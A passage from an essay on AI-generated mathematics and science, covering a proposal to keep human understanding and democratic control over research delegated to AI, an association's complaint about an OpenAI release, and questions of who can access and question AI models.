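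But their proposal also limits how people do research. Scientists should delegate a task to AI only if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keep the skills to do so. Accountable humans should still judge which questions matter and what findings mean. A machine could check whether an experiment gives the same result twice, but researchers should understand the methods they adopt, and beginners should work without AI until they are competent. This would slow some research, and the authors admit that effort spent explaining old results cannot go into finding new ones. In an emergency, they would let the people affected, or their representatives, decide democratically to suspend the demand for understanding, though reaching that decision could take time during an epidemic.

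The proposal does not bind AI companies, so researchers in a field could follow it fully and still receive 722 manuscripts in one day. The test would help mathematicians decide which to study first, but it could not slow the next release.

### Questioning the science one lives by

The day after that release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained that nobody in the field had asked for the work. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) says that OpenAI ignored an independent advisory group that had said leading AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models. According to *A curated, occasional list of essays, articles, lectures, and podcasts*, Gowers belonged to this group, which had also been advising OpenAI on how to release the results.

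Mathematical discoveries also matter to people who are not mathematicians. If a company's theorem led to better medical scanners, patients could reasonably ask why mathematicians should have been able to prevent it. Heidari and Mohseni therefore divide authority between the people affected by research, who should set its goals, and researchers, who should judge its methods and conclusions. They would keep humans in both roles even if an AI system knew everyone's values perfectly. They compare this to an election, where a machine that could predict the result with certainty still could not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from the voting.

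The analogy works for goals but not for whether a theory is true, which no vote can settle. It therefore supports human control over science more directly than human understanding of it. But people often need some understanding to exercise that control. Suppose an AI system predicts that the fish in a lake will die out unless a town stops fishing for ten years. Residents who know no biology can still say they would accept a smaller recovery in return for a shorter ban. But if they suspect that the theory leaves out a new sewage outlet, someone has to find out whether it does and how much that matters. They could ask the system to rerun the forecast with the outlet included, but if the forecast depended on a concept that no human had, they might not know what else to ask.

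Most residents already rely on biologists for such matters, and it is enough if some people understand each part of the theory and the others can question them. This makes the requirement easier to meet, but it also means that a town could lose its ability to object if a few specialists retire without successors.

Residents would also need access to the system. Vaishnavi Sundararajan of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi raises this concern about mathematics in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. She doubts that ordinary academics will have systems comparable to the ones companies spend millions of dollars on. If a company owned the lake model, even a biologist who knew exactly what to ask would need the company's permission to run the forecast again.
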